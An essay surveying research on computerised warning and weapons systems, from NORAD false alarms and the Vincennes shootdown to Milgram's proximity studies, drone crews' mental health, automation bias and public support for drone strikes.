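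Borning also feared that one side's precautions would alarm the other. The Soviets might have noticed 100 bombers starting their engines and raised their own alert, which American sensors would then have detected. Pentagon officials saw no such response in June 1980. When an assistant secretary of defense was asked whether a chain reaction could happen another time, he replied, "I'm going to duck that question." Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

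A few alarms that ended peacefully cannot show how safe the system was. If each one had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to nuclear war, which would be an appalling risk, four in a row would still end peacefully 96 percent of the time.

The officers caught the errors by comparing one source with another, including satellites and radars that also relied on computers. They also needed time. By Brown's account, the November alarm took almost six minutes to resolve, about as long as the entire warning a submarine attack would give. The human checks worked, but they depended on conditions that launch on warning and faster missiles would tend to remove.

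Bad management also caused some of the faults. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, blamed delays and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that false events were continuing and that up-to-date equipment would not be ready before 1992.

### Can better engineering solve the problem?

Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the Pentagon, thought a careful design could make launch on warning safe enough to use if American submarines ever became vulnerable. In his design, satellites would detect a massive attack, and about 50 missiles would take off unarmed and then be armed in flight by a short coded message. Garwin calculated that even if 1,000 stray signals a minute reached the missiles, the risk of one matching the code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

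Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it missed the main danger, that people might send the correct code because of a false warning. The plan also gave up the second kind of sensor. The Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and, not knowing they were unarmed, might fire back.

He argued more broadly that engineers can become confident in a complex system only by using it for a long time under real conditions, and nobody could create a series of nuclear crises to find the faults. Adding backup components could also introduce new faults. The first space shuttle, for example, carried four identical computers for safety, and a timing fault between them delayed the launch. Mathematical proof had limits too. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, noted that programmers had proved some small operating systems correct. But such a proof establishes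 only that a program matches its specification, so a proven program would still have misidentified the moon as missiles in 1960.

Borning argued that there was considerable doubt whether the systems could be reliable enough, and that this doubt was sufficient reason not to depend on them. He did not prove that an accidental war was likely, and said he was not trying to. In Scientific American (1985), Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, also discussed "an ineradicable residue of uncertainty" about nuclear war that would remain however good the equipment and training were.

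In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year programme costing about $600 million. It aimed to advance AI through three military projects: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier's commander. The battle manager would combine reports into a picture of the enemy's forces, suggest what the enemy might intend, propose responses and estimate their results. It would also explain its reasoning, as Buchanan had asked of such programs in 1976. DARPA expected commanders to need this help because battles were becoming too fast and complicated for people to follow unaided.

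In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Smith and Lucy Suchman replied on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that computer scientists in California had founded out of concern about nuclear war. They argued that AI programs were least reliable in new and confusing situations, and that war consists largely of such situations. If weapons had become too fast for human judgement, they thought governments should slow the weapons down, through arms control for example, instead of automating the judgement. Borning saw the same danger in software that merges reports from many sensors. With more data and less time, people would have less chance to check the result, and the program would not usually warn them that it was facing a situation it could not handle.

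Defenders of such software could argue, as they usually do, that faster sorting leaves commanders more time to think. But the extra time would help only if commanders used it to check the program's conclusions.

### Weizenbaum on refusing the work

Weizenbaum thought computer scientists should refuse to build such systems. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), an interview by Diana ben-Aaron for MIT's student newspaper, he said that the Strategic Computing Initiative was "fundamentally three weapons systems and nothing else". A colleague had defended it in print by suggesting that it might lead to televisions that changed channels by voice command. Weizenbaum answered this kind of argument by saying that doctors who wanted antitoxins would work on antitoxins, not on germ warfare.

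Weizenbaum also applied the idea of psychological distance to researchers. In an essay reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1987), he described a doctoral student who wanted to let a child give spoken orders to a cartoon kitten and bear. He then imagined the same technology in a fighter plane. The computer assistant reports a column of tanks, the pilot tells it to destroy them and not to bother him next time, and a young man much like the student burns to death below. The student could avoid asking about this because he saw his work as being about toys. Weizenbaum had worried in 1972 about bomber pilots who never saw their victims, and he now worried that researchers might never learn that their work had victims.

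Many researchers replied that a computer is only a tool and that they could not know how others would use it. Weizenbaum granted that this might be true in an ideal society, but he argued that in the actual one, armed forces paid for most computer research and adopted almost every result they could. He concluded that researchers had a duty to ask how their work would finally be used, and to continue only if they would be willing to carry out that use with their own hands.

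He had a new answer to people who said that someone else would do the work anyway. He argued that a strike by every scientist would certainly be effective, but that persuading a few colleagues or making the subject respectable to discuss would also help, to a lesser degree. This modest claim is hard to reconcile with his insistence that the arms race "cannot go on without us", because the arms race depends on the profession as a whole but on almost no individual member.

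The alarms at NORAD raise a harder objection to refusing military work. Weizenbaum did not reject all such work, and he compared a country's need for armed forces to a city's need for a fire department. But he gave little guidance on which projects to accept. Whoever added an error check to NORAD's messages was working for the military and making an accidental war less likely. If the most conscientious engineers had refused such jobs, less careful ones might have done them. Nathaniel Borenstein, a pacifist and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed to help the military. In the autumn of 1987 he flew to Germany to advise a NATO working group on the computer systems used in modern warfare, which amazed his old friends.

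### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system whose computers combined radar and other signals into tracks on the crew's screens. The airliner appeared as a symbol and was too far away for the crew to recognise by eye. Early on, an operator reported a radio identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. As it came closer, crew members called out that it was descending and speeding up, as if to attack. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning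 of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found from the ship's recorded data that the aircraft had been climbing the whole time and transmitting a civilian code. The operator had probably left his equipment aimed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that under stress the crew had unconsciously distorted what they read to fit the attack they expected. The Pentagon did not discipline anyone.

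At NORAD people had corrected the computers' errors, but the crew of the *Vincennes* made a mistake even though their computers had the right information. The design of the screens contributed, because the large displays in front of Rogers did not show altitude and he depended on what others read out from smaller ones. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the captain but recommended improving the displays. Commander David Carlson, whose frigate was nearby, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat, so the information available did not make firing unavoidable.

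Lack of time is part of the explanation, but waiting was also dangerous. Rogers knew that in May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had fired two missiles at another American ship, the *Stark*, killing 37 sailors, and that its crew had not fired back. He also had no equivalent of NORAD's second sensor, because everyone advising him was reading the same picture, and some of them misread it.

The shooting was an unintended escalation from a fight with gunboats to the destruction of an airliner full of civilians, but it did not widen the war. Iran protested at the United Nations, and two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq that its exhaustion had made hard to avoid. Iran's leaders had days to consider their response, while a government that believed nuclear missiles were on the way would have had minutes.

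## Does distance make killing easier? From Milgram to drone crews

The crew of the *Vincennes* would probably have held their fire if they had been close enough to see the airliner, but they would also have seen that it was not a fighter. The case therefore does not show that people find it harder to kill someone they can see. A fair test has to compare people who all know what they are doing to the victim and differ only in how close they are to him.

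### Milgram's proximity conditions

Stanley Milgram, a Yale psychologist, made this comparison in some of the obedience experiments he ran from August 1961 to May 1962. A volunteer acted as "teacher" in what he believed was a study of memory. Each time a "learner" made a mistake, an experimenter told the teacher to give him a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram wanted to know how many teachers would continue to 450 volts.

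Four versions of the experiment, each with 40 teachers, varied how close the teacher was to the learner. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against the handwritten data sheets. When the learner was in an adjoining room and did not cry out, 26 teachers (65 percent) gave the strongest shock. Hearing him scream through the wall made almost no difference, with 25 giving the strongest shock. The number fell to 16 when the learner sat in the same room, and to 12 (30 percent) when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand against the shock plate. The listeners at Nakhon Phanom, who could hear soldiers talking on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, were in a similar position to the teachers who heard screams from the next room.

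A gap of three or four people between two groups of 40 could easily be chance. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and estimated the separate effects of 14 features. People still obeyed less when they were closer to the learner. They also obeyed less when they had a personal tie to the learner, and only 3 of 20 gave the strongest shock to a friend or relative.

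Dividing the work had a larger effect than moving the learner to another room. In one version, the participant only read out the questions while a second "teacher", secretly working for Milgram, gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. This version most resembles a targeting staff, in which the analyst who proposes a building does not drop the bomb. The companion's willingness to go on may explain part of the effect but is unlikely to explain all of it, because when two companions in another version urged participants to keep giving the shocks themselves, only 29 of 40 did.

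Distance from the experimenter, by contrast, reduced obedience. When he left the teacher alone with a telephone number to call, 9 of 40 went to 450 volts, and when he left recorded instructions, 15 did. When teachers could choose the voltage themselves, only one of 40 went that far, although the learner was still out of sight in the next room. Distance from the victim made people readier to hurt him when told to, but it did not make them want to. A modern military network could combine both conditions for obedience, with the victim thousands of miles away and a commander's voice in the operator's headset.

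The experiments had serious flaws. Many participants seem to have suspected a trick, and tape recordings show the experimenter often pressed people harder than his script allowed. Suspicion is a particular problem for the proximity results, because a teacher who never sees the learner may find it easier to believe the shocks are fake. Some of the 26 who went to the end in the first version may therefore not have thought they were harming anyone.

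For ethical reasons, researchers can no longer repeat Milgram's full experiment. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the learner with a computer-generated woman. Of their 34 participants, 23 saw and heard her, and 11 communicated with her only by text. Everyone knew she did not exist, but those who could see and hear her tended to react as though the shocks were real. An artificial image can evidently disturb the person causing harm, so there is reason to doubt that screens always numb the people who use them.

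Video may still be a poor substitute for meeting someone. In *Making Decisions From a Distance*, Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish (2015) found that the effect of video depended on how participants saw themselves. Those who defined themselves largely through their relationships recommended riskier and more painful medical treatments over a video link than face to face.

### Soldiers who did not fire

Writers on war who argue that people are naturally reluctant to kill often cite a figure from S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who served as an Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that fewer than 25 percent of American infantrymen in battle had fired their weapons. American Heritage reports that he generally put the figure as low as 15 percent.

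Dave Grossman, an American army officer who had taught psychology at West Point, built on this claim in *On Killing* (1995). He argued that most people have a deep resistance to killing others, and that better training had later overcome much of it in soldiers. In his account, the resistance is greatest for a man with a knife or a bayonet and weakest for bomber crews and gunners who never see their victims. He thought screens and weapon sights also create a "mechanical" distance, because the target seems less real through them.

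Historians have found little support for Marshall's figure. Marshall said he got his numbers by interviewing groups of enlisted men soon after a fight. Spiller's *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988) challenged the figure, and Chambers's *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (2003) added the testimony of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to several of these interviews in Korea in 1953. Marshall sat in a bunker with about six tired soldiers, asked what they had seen and done, and jotted down a few notes. The subject of firing came up only incidentally, and he did not ask every man about it.

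An Army captain who accompanied Marshall in Europe could not recall him ever asking who had fired. Marshall claimed to have filled some 800 notebooks, but researchers have found only a few, and his papers contain no statistical analysis. Chambers concludes that the figure was probably a guess, which Marshall chose because he thought his argument needed a dramatic number.

Marshall later estimated that more than half of the front-line infantrymen in Korea fired their weapons. Even if both of his figures were right, they would be weak evidence about the effect of distance. A rifleman may fail to fire because he is frightened, cannot see anyone to shoot at or does not want to give away his position. The enemy was also not twice as far away in Korea as in Europe, so something other than distance must have doubled the rate.

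Grossman's ranking of weapons by distance could still be correct, but it needs other evidence. Comparing soldiers with different weapons is difficult because a man with a bayonet is in far more danger than a gunner ten miles behind the line. If the man with the bayonet hesitates, the reason may be reluctance to kill or fear for his own life.

### Killing ladybirds

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of distance in an experiment published in 2017. Participants operated a machine that appeared to kill ladybirds. Some sat in the same room as it, while others controlled it remotely and believed it was in another room or another state. The machine was a convincing fake, and no ladybirds died.

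Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that people in the same room as a killing machine killed, or thought they killed, fewer insects than people who operated it remotely. Those who believed the machine was in another state did not kill significantly more than those who believed it was in another room. Rutchick and colleagues inferred that the effect was "driven more by psychological remoteness than spatial distance".

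Milgram found a similar pattern, in that obedience changed little until the teacher and the learner were in the same room. If being in the same room is what matters, a drone operator in Nevada may feel no more remote from the target than a gunner a few miles away. But finding no difference between two groups is only weak evidence that none exists.

Unlike a questionnaire, the experiment recorded what people did when they thought the deaths were real. Researchers use insects because they cannot let volunteers kill people. In 2012, Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff found that killing some insects led participants to kill more. They told The Psychologist that they wanted "to aid an understanding of situations in which people kill other people".

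There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this result to soldiers. Most people swat insects now and then without much thought. Someone sitting beside the machine may also hold back out of disgust at crushed insects rather than sympathy. The volunteers in such experiments, who are usually students, have no enemy to fear. Soldiers have orders, training and comrades to protect, and those pressures might overwhelm a small effect of distance. On the other hand, distance might matter more in war than in the laboratory, because most people are much more reluctant to kill a person than a ladybird, so distance has more reluctance to reduce. The experiment supports the claim that distance can make killing easier, but it cannot show how large the effect is for soldiers.

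A soldier may also believe that the person he kills deserves it. Many psychologists have argued that people harm others more easily when they stop seeing them as fully human, although Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, thought that weaknesses in earlier research made it uncertain whether this view of victims led to violence or resulted from it. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, found that seeing victims as less human made people more willing to support harming them for practical gain, but not more willing to support violence they considered morally right. If most soldiers think their side's violence is justified, a screen that makes victims seem less human may change the soldiers' behaviour less than Grossman's theory predicts.

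### What drone crews see, and how many become ill

Drone crews are thousands of miles from their targets but often see them better than the pilot of a fast jet does, whereas the men on the balcony at Nakhon Phanom had only a trace on a map. The crew of an American Predator or Reaper consists of a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator, who can work from a base in the United States. They may watch a man for hours before a strike, and afterwards they inspect the damage and the dead. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, assumed that a full-time operator spends 30 to 50 hours a week watching live operations. Operators may see the deaths of civilians or of American soldiers they are trying to protect.

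Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people keep reliving a violent or frightening event, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge. The anonymous questionnaire asked how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month. Forty-seven operators, or 4.3 percent, reported symptoms that met the criteria for the disorder. For comparison, they cite rates of 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from deployment, and of about 3.5 percent among American adults in any one year.

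Only 49 percent of the operators took part. The true rate would be about 2 percent if none of the others had symptoms, but higher than 4.3 percent if people in distress were the least willing to answer. Air Force medical records showed that doctors had diagnosed and treated PTSD in fewer than 1 percent of drone operators. Some people with symptoms may never have asked for help, but a questionnaire also picks up people whom a doctor would not diagnose.

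Operators who worked more than 50 hours a week or had been in their post for more than two years were more likely to meet the criteria. The analysis did not include how many strikes each person had taken part in, so it cannot separate the effects of killing from those of overwork.

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber made the most direct comparison of drone pilots with other aircrew, using the medical records of everyone who flew as an Air Force pilot from 2003 to 2011. Psychiatric News (2013) reports that they compared 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft on 12 mental health outcomes. The drone pilots had a rate 60 percent higher, according to Time, but the difference was no longer significant after Otto and Webber allowed for age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier mental health problems. Both groups had lower rates than the Air Force as a whole.

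Medical records up to June 2019 include many more drone pilots (2,687) and show a difference between them and pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjustment for age, sex, race and deployments, drone pilots had a rate of mental health and behavioural problems 56 percent lower than Air Force personnel who were neither pilots nor drone crew. For pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed, the rate was 69 percent lower than in the same comparison group. Other members of drone crews, such as sensor operators, had about the same overall rate as the comparison group but a 32 percent higher rate of PTSD. The rates for pilots may be underestimates, because a pilot who receives a psychiatric diagnosis can lose permission to fly for months and so has a reason not to report symptoms.

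The results for the Army are more reassuring. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, used the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 who had worked as drone operators. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 percent of the operators and 6.87 percent of the others. The operators were younger and less likely to have been in combat, which explains some of the gap. After these and other differences were taken into account, their risk of a diagnosis was still 34 percent lower.

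But Nelson and colleagues compared drone operators with soldiers in all other jobs, some of whom had fought on the ground, rather than with aircrew. Most Army drones are also used mainly to find and watch the enemy, although one type, the Gray Eagle, carries missiles. The operators were less likely than the other soldiers to have taken the standard PTSD screening test. Among those who took it, the two groups had similar scores after adjustment.

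In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) gave questionnaires to 41 drone operators in Israel, 78 percent of whom had watched scenes from the battlefield. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level at which doctors would suspect a disorder. A study this small could easily miss a problem that affected one operator in 20.

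PTSD may be the wrong measure of psychological harm to drone operators. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, argue that operators suffer mainly from moral injury, the guilt and shame that come from acting against one's own beliefs. An operator who is in no danger may also not meet the formal definition of PTSD. The review reports more guilt among crews who carry out strikes than among those who only watch. This would be valuable evidence, because both groups use similar screens but only one kills.

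However, the review bases that comparison partly on the work of Nelson and colleagues, who treated all Army drone operators as one group. It also says that Nelson and colleagues found PTSD in 8.2 percent of operators, but their figure is 3.26 percent.

Congress has asked for better data. *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (DefenseScoop, 2025) described a study that would cover burnout and moral injury as well as PTSD, depression and anxiety. The law as passed includes analysts who examine combat images or assess targets, and requires a comparison with the crews of conventional combat aircraft (Army Times, 2026). The services have also tried to separate operators' shifts more clearly from their home lives, to prevent what some call "psychological whiplash". Researchers do not yet know much about its long-term effects.

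### Distress afterwards and reluctance beforehand

Even if drone crews suffered as much as other aircrew after killing, the screen could still have made it easier for them to fire. A sensor operator might guide a missile to a figure on a road with little hesitation, but be left with a terrible memory of the hour he then spent watching the dead man's family collect the body.

People can keep harming someone even when doing so distresses them. Many of Milgram's teachers sweated, trembled and stuttered but went on pressing the switches. An observer who saw only their distress might have wrongly concluded that their inhibitions were restraining them.

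Low rates of illness are just as hard to interpret. Distance might have dulled the operators' feelings, or they might have believed the killing was right, mostly watched empty roads, or hidden their symptoms to keep flying. Some of the distress may come from watching American soldiers die, and that distress is weak evidence of how readily an operator would kill.

To measure reluctance, researchers would have to record what crews do before a strike. They could count how often drone crews ask for more time, question an identification or refuse to fire, and compare those counts with the counts for pilots who have similar targets and the same rules. The comparison would still be imperfect. A drone can circle for hours, while a pilot may be short of fuel or under fire, so a drone crew that waited longer would not necessarily be more reluctant to kill.

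The medical studies recorded none of this. They also cannot show whether distress changes what an operator does next time. After a bad strike, he might become more hesitant or learn to feel less.

### The moral buffer

A computer might also make its user feel less responsible. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, called this effect a moral buffer, psychological distancing that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She used the idea in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, an article about weapons that need little human supervision, and later applied it to software that helps people make decisions in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*.

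Suppose a program marks a house as a target, with a score of 94 out of 100, and an officer clicks a button to approve the attack. He may feel that he has only confirmed the program's decision. If the house turns out to contain a family, he can say that the system selected it. He could feel this way even while looking at a clear picture of the front door, so better video would not necessarily make him feel more responsible.

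Cummings thought the danger would be greater if users saw the interface as a legitimate authority. This is close to Milgram's setting, in which a man who seemed to be a scientist told people to continue. But Milgram's data do not clearly support her. After allowing for other differences, Haslam and colleagues found that obedience was, if anything, slightly higher when the person giving orders was apparently just another volunteer. They warned that this result may be unreliable.

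Explicit direction had a much stronger effect, since obedience was rare when nobody told the teachers to increase the voltage. If people respond to a program as they did to Milgram's experimenter, a screen that displays an instruction to strike would be more dangerous than one that shows an officer the evidence and lets him decide. Milgram did not test this, because all his authorities were human. Cummings described a possible effect but did not measure how often it occurs among officers.

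Interface designers could test for a moral buffer by giving two groups of officers the same evidence about the same simulated targets and showing only one group a program's recommendation. If the officers who saw the recommendation approved more attacks and also felt less responsible for the mistaken ones, Cummings would have strong support. If they approved more attacks but felt just as responsible, they would probably have been persuaded by the program, which is a different problem from a moral buffer.

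### Experiments on automation bias

An officer with automation bias believes the house is a military target because the program marked it, and he can make this mistake even if he feels fully responsible for the result. An officer with a moral buffer, by contrast, might doubt that the house is a target and approve the attack anyway, because he expects the blame to fall on the program.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes the air-defence systems of the US Army and Navy among its case studies. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three coalition airmen. A general instruction to distrust computers would not have helped the crew of the Navy's *Vincennes*, whose computers were right.

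*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on AI with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants completed an identification task in a national security setting, some with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge.

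Task difficulty, participants' general trust in AI and whether they had read that their adviser was highly competent also affected the results. The experiment suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it moved officers from mild distrust to excessive confidence without teaching them enough to spot mistakes. But the participants were members of the public, and those with different levels of knowledge may have differed in other ways too, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an officer took such a course.

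Horowitz and Kahn asked people to identify things, not to decide whether to kill someone. High stakes might make an officer more careful, and earlier research on algorithm aversion found that people trust programs less as the stakes rise. An officer working through a long list might instead become less careful, because each decision starts to resemble the one before.

People can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people online to check facts with the help of AI predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were too confident in their own judgement and less because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high.

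These findings are compatible, because someone can be too stubborn once he has formed an opinion and too lazy to form one when the program seems sure. For fact-checking, Agarwal and colleagues recommend letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sending the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. In targeting, that would mean attacking some people without any human decision.

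Having a person approve every target avoids that result, but he may check least carefully where the program is most confident. Suppose a program is highly confident about 100 buildings and wrong about five of them. An officer who examines each building carefully might catch four of the mistakes. If he only glances at these buildings to save his effort for doubtful cases, he might catch one. Either way, he approves the rest, so a record of his approvals would not show how carefully he looked.

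## Does remote warfare make states quicker to use force?

Critics of drones worried more about leaders' decisions than about crews' feelings. Their argument became prominent from about 2009, when Barack Obama took office and American drone strikes became much more frequent. They argued that with no pilot in danger, a president risks less politically by ordering an attack and so will order more of them. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, a study for the U.S. Army War College, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) name the writer P. W. Singer and the scholars John Kaag and Sarah Kreps among those who predicted that drones would undermine democratic accountability.

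The argument is that casualty aversion, the public's reluctance to lose its own soldiers, restrains states from using force, and that drones remove this restraint. Brown and colleagues made much the same argument in 1972 about Nixon and the sensors in Laos.

Defenders reply that drones often replace other kinds of force. A government that could not send a drone might send piloted bombers, commandos or an army, any of which might kill more people. Walsh and Schulzke raise the possibility that a lower threshold for using force could also do some good, because drones would make it easier for a government to stop a massacre it would otherwise only condemn.

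### Fifty strikes, then five hundred

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider report in "How Will Trump Wage War?" (*Political Violence at a Glance*) that American drone strikes rose from around 50 under George W. Bush to more than 500 under Obama. Each president served eight years, so the average rose from about six strikes a year to more than 60.

The increase is large, but it does not show how much force Obama would have used without drones. If he would have ordered 300 of the 500 strikes anyway, using piloted aircraft, then drones account for 200 extra attacks. If he would instead have sent soldiers into one of these countries, there would have been fewer air strikes but perhaps many more deaths. The recorded total is 500 in both cases, so critics and defenders can each cite it. The United States also had far more drones by Obama's time than in Bush's first years, which may explain part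 of the rise.

In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, Macdonald and Schneider (2017) examined the Afghanistan war from 2001 to 2013. They attribute Obama's heavy reliance on drones to his caution, and Bush's greater willingness to use piloted aircraft to his greater readiness to take risks. They scored each president's willingness to take risks by classifying the verbs in his statements, such as "threaten" or "promise". Bush's approach to risk changed with circumstances, while Obama's stayed constant.

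If they are right, some of the increase came from a switch in weapons rather than a greater use of force. But without drones, a cautious president might have sent pilots or done nothing, and a study of which weapons presidents chose cannot show which he would have done. The study also compares only two presidents, who differed in many ways besides their attitude to risk.

There is some testimony that drones led to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. In a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute (CNAS 2018), an author who had sat in on government meetings about drones recalled that they "offered options where previously there were none", or none so simple. Officials may use force more often when they have an easy way to do it. However, the remark describes only how the choice looked to people in Washington, not how many strikes resulted.

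### Would voters support more attacks?

The critics' argument holds only if the public objects less to an attack when no soldier is at risk. Walsh and Schulzke tested this in early 2015 with more than 3,000 Americans recruited through an online labour market. Each participant read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. Depending on the story, the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its purpose was to hit terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, or protect a government from its internal enemies. About 300 people read each story.

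In the drone stories, no American personnel would be at risk. In the stories about piloted aircraft, the enemy probably had no weapons that could hit the aircraft, and the stories about ground troops did not mention risk. As expected, readers predicted the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They then rated their approval of the attack on a four-point scale.

People supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four purposes. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except for stopping mass killings. But changing the weapon moved the average only slightly, from just below "somewhat approve" towards "somewhat disapprove". The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women. Support also depended on the purpose of the attack and was highest for attacks on terrorists.

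Even a small increase in public support from using drones could matter when voters are closely divided. If 48 percent would support an attack by ground troops and using drones added five points, the attack would have majority support. The same increase would still leave it well short of a majority if only 30 percent had supported it to begin with. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that critics were right to worry but that drones alone were unlikely to cause many more wars.

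Even this small effect may come from how the experiment presented the choice. Someone who reads about a planned drone strike may assume that the place is too dangerous for soldiers, while someone who reads about ground troops may assume that it is fairly safe, so the two would be judging different situations. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) repeated the experiment three times, but led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops. They then found no difference in support for the attack. This does not prove that no difference exists, but it is a serious problem for the critics, particularly since Walsh had helped to report the original effect.

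Europeans give similarly mixed answers. *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes* (2025) reports four surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. In all three countries, people preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, but supported drone strikes less after reading about the moral objections. Telling people that drones reduce the risk to soldiers did not significantly change their support. If they preferred drones because they wanted to protect soldiers, one might expect this information to increase their support. It may not have done so because everyone already knew that drones carry no pilots.

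People may also like drones because they expect them to work. Walsh and Schulzke note that in June 2014, when Americans were debating whether to attack the militant group Islamic State, the polling organisation Quinnipiac asked which weapons they preferred. Many more chose drones and cruise missiles than piloted aircraft, but the largest group wanted both. Someone who cared only about American lives would have had no reason to add piloted aircraft, which put their crews at risk.

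None of these surveys measured what leaders do. Presidents often act without asking the public, and voters judge them on much more than a single strike. In their later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke also attribute the popularity of drones to their accuracy and to fewer civilian deaths. A leader who shared the public's view might order more strikes because he believed they killed fewer bystanders.

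### What players did after losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, asked whether governments retaliate less when a drone is shot down than when a crew is lost. He recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones, for seven games in teams of three to five. Each team played American military planners and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

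In the scenario, the United States was helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small propeller aircraft, and that its crew of four had died. Everything else was the same, and Lin-Greenberg assigned the players at random.

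None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended air strikes. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another proposed sanctions and fighter escorts, and threatened force if there was another attack. All three teams that lost a crew recommended attacks on Katunian targets, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have struck anyway, the three strikes would all fall in the crewed games only once in 35 times, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. The more serious limits are that the players were all American, faced no opponent who could respond, and did not have to win an election.

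Lin-Greenberg recorded the teams' discussions as well as their choices. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. An Army officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." A colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Anger explained only part of their choices. Most of the discussion on every team was about preventing another attack without starting a war, and some players who had lost only a drone still worried that a weak response would invite more shootdowns.

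Here psychological distance had the opposite of the effect Weizenbaum feared. The players' own loss seemed remote, so they felt it less and had less desire for revenge.

A follow-up survey of 158 American military officers helps separate the effect of a crew's death from the effect of having a crew aboard. The officers read a similar story and chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. In the versions with a crewed aircraft, the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, officers chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. They seem to have regarded an attack on a crewed aircraft as worse, whatever happened to the pilot.

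### The Global Hawk and other real shootdowns

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Tension was already high because President Donald Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The case closely resembles Lin-Greenberg's game, since in both a missile destroyed an unarmed reconnaissance drone and nobody died.

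The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombing Iran. Trump said "We had nobody in the drone" and that a pilot would have made "a big, big difference". The aircraft's price seems to have mattered little to him, though a Global Hawk cost roughly 30 times as much as the Predator in the game.

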